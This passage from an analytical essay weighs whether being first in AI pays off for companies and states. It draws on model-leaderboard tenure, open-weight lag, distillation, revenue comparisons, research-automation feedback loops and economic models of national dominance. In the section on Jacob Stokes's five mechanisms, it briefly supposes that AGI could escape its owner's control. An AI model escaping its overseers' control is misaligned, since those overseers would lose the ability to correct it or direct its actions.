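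Talk of a race cannot fully explain the competition. Google would have responded to ChatGPT even if nobody had ever used the word "race", because its income was at stake. Such talk probably has a larger effect between governments, which don't compete for customers and have to judge a rival's intentions partly from what its leaders announce.

### What China's leaders were after

The public record up to 2025 suggests that China's leaders cared more about using AI widely than about reaching AGI first. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for its "AI Plus" policy, which aimed to bring AI into science, industry, public services and daily life. The council wanted the use of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It would have had little reason to set adoption targets for 2030 if it expected a single AI system to settle the race within a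 few years.

Spending gives the same impression. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in that financial year. But Chinese companies could not freely buy the best chips, so their modest spending may reflect American controls as much as Chinese priorities. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

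Liang also said his aim was AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI and then superintelligence as his company's goals. Companies' goals are not government policy, though a government can adopt them quickly. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which at the time could have meant systems like ChatGPT. Depending on the translation, an American official would see either a rival in the race to AGI or a government that wanted its own chatbots.

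The two aims also overlap, because chips, power stations and trained engineers can serve a hospital's AI system as well as an AGI project. A secret programme would not appear in published guidelines. There is little evidence that Beijing was making an all-out effort to reach AGI before America, but a secret or future effort remains possible.

### Acting before there is proof

Supporters of an American race answer that a state cannot safely wait for proof, because by then it may be too far behind to catch up. They argue that wrongly believing a rival to be harmless could be much worse than wasting money on a programme. The Manhattan Project is their natural example. American and British leaders feared a German atomic bomb and could not know that in 1942 the German army had given up trying to build one quickly. Allied investigators found convincing evidence only in late 1944. The Soviet test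 of 1949, which came years before American intelligence expected it, shows that a government can also underestimate a rival.

Countries have also overestimated their rivals. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed the United States was ahead. By then the belief had helped justify a large American build-up, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to expand their own forces.

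A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the American government assigns the following losses to each outcome.

| | China is not racing to AGI | China is racing to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 0 | 100 |
| The United States races | 5 | 30 |

If the chance that China is racing is 10 percent regardless of what America does, the expected loss is 10 if America holds back and 7.5 if it races. America should then race, even though China probably isn't racing. But suppose an American race would raise the chance that China races from 10 to 60 percent. The expected loss from racing is then 20, twice the loss from holding back. With these numbers, holding back is better whenever racing would raise the chance above 20 percent.

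The argument from uncertainty is therefore sound only if a state's choice has little effect on its rival's. It also assumes that a state must either race or fall hopelessly behind. A government could instead keep its laboratories strong, watch its rival closely and prepare to speed up. If this let it catch up in time and reduced the loss from a Chinese head start from 100 to 40, the expected loss from holding back would be 4, less than the expected loss from racing even if China never reacted. Whether it could catch up in time depends on how fast the takeoff is.

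## Whether the market has rewarded being first, 2022 to 2026

Nobody has yet seen a takeoff, but the sale of large AI models since 2022 allows a small-scale test of the winner-take-all claim. If the claim holds for this market, the firm that gets ahead should keep the best model, widen its lead over rivals and take a growing share of sales. OpenAI is the natural test case because ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot with a mass audience, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly the strongest model of its time.

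Good and Bostrom expected a runaway lead from machines that do most of the work of improving themselves, but in these years people still directed most of that work. The market can therefore show only how fast followers catch up with a leader that depends on human researchers. A leader whose machines did most of the research might be harder to catch.

### How long the best model stays the best

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the steps from one leader to the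 next are now more frequent but smaller than when GPT-4 appeared.

This is weaker evidence against a lasting lead than it seems, because the index ranks models and the claim is about firms. Five of the six longest leads belonged to OpenAI, and its models were often overtaken by its own newer ones. OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini in December 2024, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 in October 2025. The release dates and scores in Epoch's data suggest that OpenAI had the top model for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and early June 2026.

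OpenAI led for a long time, but often by very little. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.6 and 155.9 on Epoch's index. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In June ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. The data Epoch published with its study of leads instead puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, so the index can't be used to tell which model was better.

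### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful measure of how long a lead lasts, because no firm can keep a capability to itself once an open model has it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which Meta's Llama 3 did in 2024. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, and it found an average of four months for the period since January 2026.

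The four-month figure may understate the gap. Epoch AI also puts it at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag varies by task. Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in breaking into computer systems, as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

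The lag also depends on how it is measured. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scores well below GPT-5.4, and the first closed model to match GLM-5.2's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which would make followers look closer than they are.

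The followers are still close behind the leaders by any of these measures. Their lag shrank from more than a year to a few months, then stopped shrinking and may have grown a little. If the lag stays the same while the leaders advance, a leader can always sell something that nobody else can offer for free, but it has to keep replacing it.

### DeepSeek's R1

The best-known case of catching up began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they learn to do so by trying many problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI didn't explain the method in detail and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked in a similar way, along with a description of its training. Epoch judged in its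 newsletter that R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that AI companies might need fewer chips than expected.

R1 showed that a follower could copy an important advance within months, despite American limits on the chips it could buy, but not that the follower could take the leader's customers. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but adds that it did not fully catch up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but companies did keep paying for closed models. Cloutier and colleagues think the open models of summer 2026 are different, because GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the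 programming and other multi-step tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue soar.

### Copying and falling prices

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A developer sends the better model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets thousands of worked examples without having to learn how to produce them. DeepSeek used the method openly when it trained several small models on R1's answers. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also used outputs from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

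Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, which requires a developer to make discoveries of its own. A developer copying a better model can start only once that model is on the market, still needs chips and a good model of its own to train, and can learn only what the better model's answers reveal.

The leader also earns money when others copy its models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation of its models but has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from distillation. A company could stop distillation completely by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose all of that model's other customers.

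Competition also pushes prices down. The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, argued in February 2026 that customers can switch between AI models so easily that companies have had to pass the gains from innovation on to them. Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) quotes his evidence. OpenAI's basic subscription still cost $20 a month after three years, although the product had become far better. One analysis he cites found that the price of a million tokens (pieces of text, each somewhat shorter than a word) from a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen from $20 in late 2022 to $0.40, or by about 70 percent a year. The starting date is imprecise, because GPT-4 did not go on sale until March 2023, but it cost more than $20 then, so the true fall was at least as steep.

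A firm that invents a capability can therefore charge a high price for it only briefly. In Loury's model, the first laboratory to finish keeps the prize, whereas an AI company gets something closer to a few months of extra profit and then has to race again.

### A later entrant overtakes OpenAI

Anthropic released its first public chatbot in 2023, after ChatGPT had gained an enormous audience, and it remained much smaller than OpenAI for the next two years. But when it filed for a stock-market flotation in autumn 2026, it reported higher revenue than OpenAI was said to have. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The growth rates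 in these reports allow rough estimates of earlier quarters.

| Revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion | about 28% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | about 63% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | about 63% |

In 2025 OpenAI, the pioneer, was earning about two and a half times as much as its follower, but within a year the follower was earning 1.7 times as much as OpenAI. OpenAI had the top model on Epoch's index for nearly all of that time, so neither being first nor leading in general capability was enough to keep the larger share of sales.

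None of the quarterly figures is as reliable as audited accounts. Companies filing to go public in the United States must include audited annual results, but their quarterly results are normally unaudited, and OpenAI's come from a private presentation to investors. The two companies also count revenue differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes all sales of its models through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales. This exaggerates Anthropic's lead by an unknown amount, but Anthropic's revenue would have to fall by about 41 percent under OpenAI's method to match OpenAI's $10 billion.

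Anthropic might still come to dominate the market, but the results for the third quarter of 2026 are limited evidence against that. A Wall Street Journal article by Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, described Anthropic as the industry leader and OpenAI as the company trying to catch up. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth was 132 percent and then 144 percent in the first half of the year, according to a CNBC article quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). In the third quarter it slowed to 47 percent, while OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 percent. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue therefore stopped rising as soon as OpenAI responded with better models and lower prices. If the market were tipping towards a single winner, that share should have kept rising.

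Anthropic entered the market for programming assistants after another company had opened it and served it better, as Amazon did in bookselling. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) attributes Anthropic's rise partly to Claude's popular programming tool. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had been selling a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology since 2022, almost three years before Claude Code appeared.

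### What still favours the leaders

The cost of computing keeps most would-be rivals out. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is more than 13 years' revenue at its third-quarter rate. Computing and infrastructure cost it about $10 billion in that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend what a leading model costs, and judges that three of them, including Meta and xAI, have had little success for their money. A market with so few competitors is concentrated, but the three companies' poor results also show that heavy spending doesn't guarantee a leading position. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic in first place but warned that its lead could be fleeting, since Google planned to raise $80 billion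 for its own AI build-out.

Anthropic also buys much of its computing from Amazon and Google, which sell AI models of their own. Hanson listed buying from rivals as one of the conditions for a narrow gap between competitors. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the investors who put $26 billion into Anthropic when it went public. If Anthropic wins, Google will profit as its supplier and shareholder, so the contest would not be winner-take-all.

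ChatGPT's audience is the best evidence that the market still rewards being first. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in autumn 2026, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies a weekly total of almost 1.2 billion. Many people know no other chatbot. But its share of the market has probably fallen. The Improbability Company, a blog, cites an estimate that ChatGPT had about 79 percent of web traffic to generative AI services in September 2025, and the newsletter The Changelog puts its share of the market for AI assistants at 46.4 percent at the end of May 2026. Neither source is strong, and the two figures may measure different things, so the decline may be smaller than they suggest.

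Social networks such as Facebook were hard to displace because people's friends were on them, but a chatbot such as Claude answers questions just as well for someone whose friends don't use it. A large audience does give a company more data on what users want, which could in principle lead to better models and still more users. But if this effect were strong, it should have protected OpenAI, which had by far the most users.

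Business customers may be harder to move. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that Claude Code has 54 percent of the corporate market for AI programming tools. Customers have built it into their systems for testing and releasing software and proving compliance. PitchBook expects leads on benchmarks to fade within months but these ties to last. A bank that has spent a year getting a tool approved may stay with Anthropic even if another model is slightly better, so Furman's claim that switching is easy fits someone who types questions into a chat window better than it fits the bank. These ties are what the older business literature calls switching costs. They help whichever company sold to a customer first, but they bind only the customers it already has.

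Public comparisons also leave out models that only their developers can use. Epoch's data, for example, lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without a score. Government restrictions can also lead a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models without a licence, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Raffi Krikorian quoted on the website A Simple Model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities fast enough, so it switched the models off for everyone.

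A company can use a model it has held back for its own research, so it may be further ahead than any ranking shows. Rivals also can't distil the model, because they can't send it questions. But several companies hold models back, so the actual gap between two of them could be smaller than the public one. Outsiders can't tell whether it is larger or smaller, and Fudenberg and colleagues found that firms compete hardest when they can't see how far ahead a rival is.

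### When AI does the research

A leader's advantage would last longer if its best model helped it build the next one faster than its rivals could build theirs. Anthropic, which publishes more about this than most companies, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures, so they are rough estimates by an interested party. It also stated in its flotation documents that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express.

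These shares are high, yet in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that came out with the model that month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of pace. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that AI takes over part of a project and does that part instantly, while people do the rest as slowly as before. The project then goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share taken over by AI)

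Automating 26 percent of the work makes the project at most 1.35 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require automating 50 percent. The 90 percent figure for code can mislead for the same reason. If programmers used to spend 30 percent of their time writing code and Claude now does nine-tenths of that, Claude has taken over 27 percent of their work. The rest of their time goes on deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

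The formula is only a rough guide. Anthropic's index may not measure shares of working time. People also have to check the AI's work, which makes the real gain smaller. The gain could be larger if a laboratory with cheap AI workers runs experiments that it would never have given a person time to run, but these extra experiments need chips, which are already scarce.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) found in September that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. The strength of such a loop depends on two effects. Better AI makes research faster, but each advance uses up the easier ideas, so the next one takes more research. If one doubling of AI's capability took six months and the next needs twice as much research, research must go twice as fast for the next doubling to take six months as well.

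- If the better AI makes research 1.4 times as fast, the next doubling takes about 8.6 months and the one after it about 12. Progress slows down unless the company adds people and chips.
- If it makes research 2.5 times as fast, the next two doublings take 4.8 and 3.8 months. Progress speeds up even if the company adds nothing.

The loop sustains itself once the gain in speed is at least as large as the rise in difficulty, a factor of two in this example. Fast progress alone does not prove that the industry has reached that point, because companies have also been adding people and chips quickly.

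Whether a lead grows depends on how much faster the leader is than its followers and how much they can copy. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, with progress measured by what the follower achieves in a month through its own research. Over the next half-year, the follower makes six months of progress through its own research and gains another two months, a third of the original gap, by distilling the leader's models and learning from what the leader publishes. The leader has better AI for its own research, which makes it faster by some percentage.

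| Leader's extra speed | Its lead half a year later |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 months |
| 33% | 6 months |
| 50% | 7 months |
| 100% | 10 months |

With these invented numbers, the leader has to work a third faster than its rival to stay six months ahead. If a longer lead also brings a larger speed advantage, leads above that threshold keep growing and leads below it keep shrinking. A modest change in the strength of this feedback could therefore turn a market in which followers catch up into one in which they can't.

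The advantage also has to be exclusive. If a company sells its best programming model to everyone, its rivals' engineers get faster too, and the whole industry can speed up without the leader pulling away. The company can keep the extra speed for itself by reserving the model for its own researchers, but it then gives up revenue. If AI research were lengthening leads, the first public sign would probably be a growing gap between the best closed models and those of the followers. The open-weight lag rose from three months to four between Epoch's two studies, but a change that small could have many causes.

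### Who needs the best model

In an October 2026 interview, Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, Furman doubts that anyone can win and expects constant racing without a finish line. He compares AI companies to makers of ever faster cars. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but for ordinary drivers anything above 100 is irrelevant. Similarly, the very best model will matter in cybersecurity and some advanced research, but most other users will manage with a much weaker one. The companies may therefore be racing for a shrinking part of the market.

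What companies sell gives some evidence that routine work doesn't need the most advanced models. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two others in its range. If a model can already read an invoice correctly, a better one adds little. *A Simple Model* also says that cheap models are starting to win favour, partly because of the government's restrictions on the most advanced ones.

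However, demand for the best models grew enormously in the year before Furman spoke. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost four times its revenue for all of 2025, which was $4.59 billion according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Customers paid for the best models although free ones were only months behind. Better AI makes new tasks possible, whereas Furman's comparison assumes that people want the same journey however fast the car goes. If a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the job 37 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes it 90 percent of the time. Only the second model could do the job unsupervised, although the two would seem equally good at answering single questions.

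In some work, the value of a model also depends on how good the opponent's model is. A company defending its network needs to find its weak points before an attacker does, however good both models are. But an attacker whose model is slightly behind may still be able to do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

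Furman thinks the companies' valuations and spending are what one would expect if they were competing in a winner-take-most market, like search, which Google won, or social networking, which Meta won. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), in The Korea Times, reported that Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These valuations would be the same whether investors expected both companies to prosper side by side or expected one of them to eventually take a prize of $3.25 trillion, with a 62 percent chance that it would be Anthropic. We can therefore infer from them that investors expect the prize to be large, but not how they expect it to be divided.

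The most serious problem for Furman's argument is that the few users who need the best model include the AI companies themselves. If a better model lets its owner build the next one sooner, it matters a great deal who has it, even if every other customer would be content with last year's. But the companies also need those customers' money to pay for chips. Anthropic's revenue fell slightly short of its operating costs in the third quarter, and OpenAI spent more than twice what it took in. If ordinary users moved to cheap models in large numbers, the leaders could keep up their pace only as long as investors or governments were willing to pay for it.

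## Whether the first state would dominate the others, 2024 to 2026

Many people in Washington expect a country that leads in AI to gain much more than a leading AI company, which can lose its customers to a rival. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view there that whoever gets to something like AGI wins, because they will use it for strategic gain.

For the country with the best AI to dominate others, at least four conditions have to hold. Its lead has to be meaningful, and that lead has to last or grow. The country also has to turn better software into wealth or weapons, and its rivals have to be unable to respond.

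### The case for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that all four steps would follow. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He expected machines to take over AI research first and then the rest of science and engineering, so that a decade might bring a century's worth of inventions.

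Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a lead in superintelligence could mean in battle. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, but an American-led coalition defeated it in about 100 hours of ground fighting. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He estimated that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. Its advantages included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night, all of which Iraqi engineers would have understood. He concluded that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, or perhaps only months, could be just as decisive, and might even let the leading state find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.

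*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposes a strategy based on similar expectations. A coalition of democracies would take the lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

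Both arguments depend on how much faster technology would advance. In the same essay, Amodei listed limits on even a very intelligent machine, such as the time experiments take and people's laws and habits. For biology, he expected 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, ten times the usual pace. By the kind of conversion Kokotajlo had made in 2019, a four-month lead in weapons technology at that pace would be worth a little over three years of ordinary progress. Matching the gap of 1991 would take either a lead of two to three years at that pace, or a four-month lead with progress 60 to 90 times as fast as usual.

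Gubrud had already warned against treating the Gulf War as a guide to war between near equals. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and it gave the coalition more than five months to prepare. The coalition had spent years building its weapons and learning to use them, which a country that is ahead only in the laboratory has yet to do.

In *The Race to What?*, a reply to a later essay by Amodei, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression. But he asks how a slight advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances should matter so little. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of this, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

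### How far ahead the United States is

The United States appears to be only months ahead of China in AI models but much further ahead in chips. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It warns against applying that figure to other capabilities. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, claims that the lead in frontier models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. Both estimates could be right, because the gap differs from task to task.

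Even a short lead in cyber tasks is valuable because a country can use it immediately, without building anything. But that lead doesn't show whose AI would be better at designing a drone or organising a factory.

The gap in computing power is much wider. GPU cluster performance measures the combined power of the linked chips that train and run AI. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's total in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. With about five times China's computing power, the United States has led by only a few months, at least on the tests that exist.

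Chips also run models once they are trained, so a lead measured in months may understate the American advantage. If both countries had equally good AI workers, the one with five times the computing power could run about five times as many of them. This advantage lasts as long as the difference in chips does, whichever country reaches AGI first.

### What four months are worth

Suppose that advanced AI lets an economy grow by 30 percent a year, far faster than any large country has managed for long. A rival of the same size follows exactly the same path four months later. Economic growth obeys the same arithmetic as Gubrud's force ratio:

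leader's advantage = (1 + annual growth)^(lead in years)

At 30 percent annual growth, a four-month lead makes the leader's economy about 9 percent larger (1.3^(1/3) ≈ 1.09). By comparison, the American economy is already about one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates, and the United States does not dominate China.

Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive. The table lists several possible sizes and shows how much faster a state would have to grow, or how long a lead it would need, to reach each one.

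| Leader's advantage | Annual growth needed with a four-month lead | Lead needed if growth is 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 238% | 1.5 years |
| 2 to 1 | 700% | 2.6 years |
| 4 to 1 | 6,300% | 5.3 years |
| 10 to 1 | 99,900% | 8.8 years |

An economy would have to double every two months for a four-month lead to produce a 4-to-1 advantage, about the ratio that Gubrud feared might make a surprise attack succeed. An economy that needs mines and power stations could hardly grow that fast.

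These figures assume that both countries grow at the same rate once they have AGI. If the leader grows by 30 percent a year and the follower stays at 3 percent, the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's doubles in about three years and grows tenfold in about ten. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a great deal if it kept the follower from ever growing as fast.

### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

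*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, examines how this could happen. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as competition in which economic feedbacks keep widening an early lead until the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is a level of power, Sytsma's term describes a process that widens a gap. It implies that the leader could dominate, but not that the leader would want to.

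Sytsma's model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how much of the economy uses it.
- The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity available to run it.

The gaps in technology, use and hardware each tend to close, because followers copy the technology, the leader runs out of new uses for it and rivals build their own data centres. But the gaps also tend to widen one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use provides experience that helps improve it. Better AI and wider use both raise income, which pays for more hardware.

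Whether the lead fades depends on which tendency is stronger. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that the technology and deployment gaps are equally large on the model's logarithmic scale. Each shrinks by 20 percent a year as the follower catches up, and each also grows because of the other. If this growth is 10 percent a year, both gaps shrink by 10 percent overall and the lead fades. If it is 30 percent, both gaps grow by 10 percent a year and keep growing. In general, the lead grows without limit if

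*β* × *ρ* > *c*₁ × *c*₂

*β* is the effect of deployment on technology, *ρ* is the effect of technology on deployment, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves. In the second case, 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, which is larger than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

A shortage of chips or electricity slows this loop, since a bloc can only use as much AI as its data centres can run. But the shortage doesn't necessarily help the follower. The leader is richer, so it can afford more data centres, which let it use more AI and become richer still. If it invests enough of its extra income in data centres, the shortage protects its lead.

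The third route is an intelligence explosion, which the model represents as a self-reinforcing technology gap. Any lead then grows, whatever happens to deployment and hardware.

Nobody knows how strong these effects would be. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges and with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader that put a tenth of its income into AI hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income. In 28 percent of the runs the gap widened more slowly, and in 21 percent it closed.

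These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, so they are not the odds of each outcome in the real world. The number for how a technology gap affects its own growth runs from −0.30, where the gap closes quickly, to 0.50, where the gap strongly speeds up its own growth. Any number above zero means an intelligence explosion, so about five runs in eight had one from the start. The hundredfold gap appeared in nearly four-fifths of those runs. In the other runs, it appeared only about 5 percent of the time, and the gap closed more than half the time.

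The upper limit of 0.50 rests on guesses. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress improves the AI the economy uses, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays exclusive to the leader because rivals cannot copy it. If only a tenth stayed exclusive, the limit would fall to about 0.2, and only about two runs in five would have an intelligence explosion.

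The length of the head start matters less than the debate about the race suggests. The gap closed in 20 to 24 percent of the runs whether the head start was 3 months or 24 months. A longer head start did make extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly to higher productivity, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent.

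Using the runs that had reached the hundredfold gap, Sytsma then tested two policies the follower could have adopted once the leader was five times as rich. The more forceful one restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and its supply chains, and the milder one keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Even at their strongest, neither did much against an intelligence explosion.

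| Strongest version of the policy | Hundredfold gap prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap prevented, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict computing and supply chains | 12% | 93% |
| Restrict access to foreign markets | 1% | 19% |

The more forceful policy worked better when the follower began it near the start, preventing the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the runs with an intelligence explosion. But the model assumes that a follower can impose these restrictions. A country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose them only if the leader still needed something from it, such as minerals or machine parts.

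Some of the model's other assumptions favour the leader. It assumes that AI can do every job a person can, that it works reliably and that nobody loses control of it. It also assumes that weaker countries don't form alliances, and that a follower far behind doesn't catch up any faster, although it would have more to copy. Sytsma notes that if such a follower did catch up faster, the gap could settle at a very large size instead of widening for ever.

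Sytsma leaves open whether a decisive economic advantage would bring political or military dominance. The United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, even though the American economy is, by rough estimates, a thousand times as large as North Korea's. That gap is ten times the most extreme one in Sytsma's report.

### From wealth to power

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines this last step in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), he argues that the first country with AGI would not automatically become supreme, because it would still have to turn AGI into growth, influence and military strength. He identifies five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power:

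- It could speed up economic growth and expand production.
- It could give a country more influence over the information people see around the world.
- It could create new military capabilities.
- It could escape its owner's control.
- It could have wider political consequences.

The first three would mostly benefit the country that has AGI, though some sooner than others. A propaganda campaign needs little more than computers, so it could start before new weapons were ready, since those need factories and training. Loss of control could leave the first country worse off than if it had come second. Other governments might seek the leader's favour or ally against it. If AGI put millions of people out of work, the leader would probably face the unrest first.

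Stokes does not think China is pursuing AGI as a formal national goal, although its fifteenth Five-Year Plan includes exploring ways to develop it. China is investing heavily in robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, which some researchers think could be a different route to general intelligence. If the two countries are on different routes, a lead measured in months is hard to interpret, because China could be six months behind on language models but ahead in machines that can work in a warehouse.

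The best models also belong to American companies rather than the American government. Segal notes that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year. The government needs the companies' cooperation to use their technology. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. A government in a real emergency could probably compel a company to cooperate, but a dispute lasting a few months would erase a lead of the same length.

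### First to invent or first to adopt

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares three industrial revolutions and argues that the countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, rather than those that invented it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead, in Ding's view because it trained many more mechanical engineers and used machine tools in many different industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in several branches of electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because the United States trained more software engineers and used computers more widely.

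The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that earlier general-purpose technologies brought broad benefits only after years of investment in skills, management and institutions. If AI follows that pattern, a few months' lead in developing it will hardly matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* warns that leading in frontier models does not guarantee that the United States and China will gain the most from AI. CSET's *National Power After AI* compares a widely adopted technology to a change in the natural environment, which strengthens some countries and weakens others depending on their population, resources and institutions.

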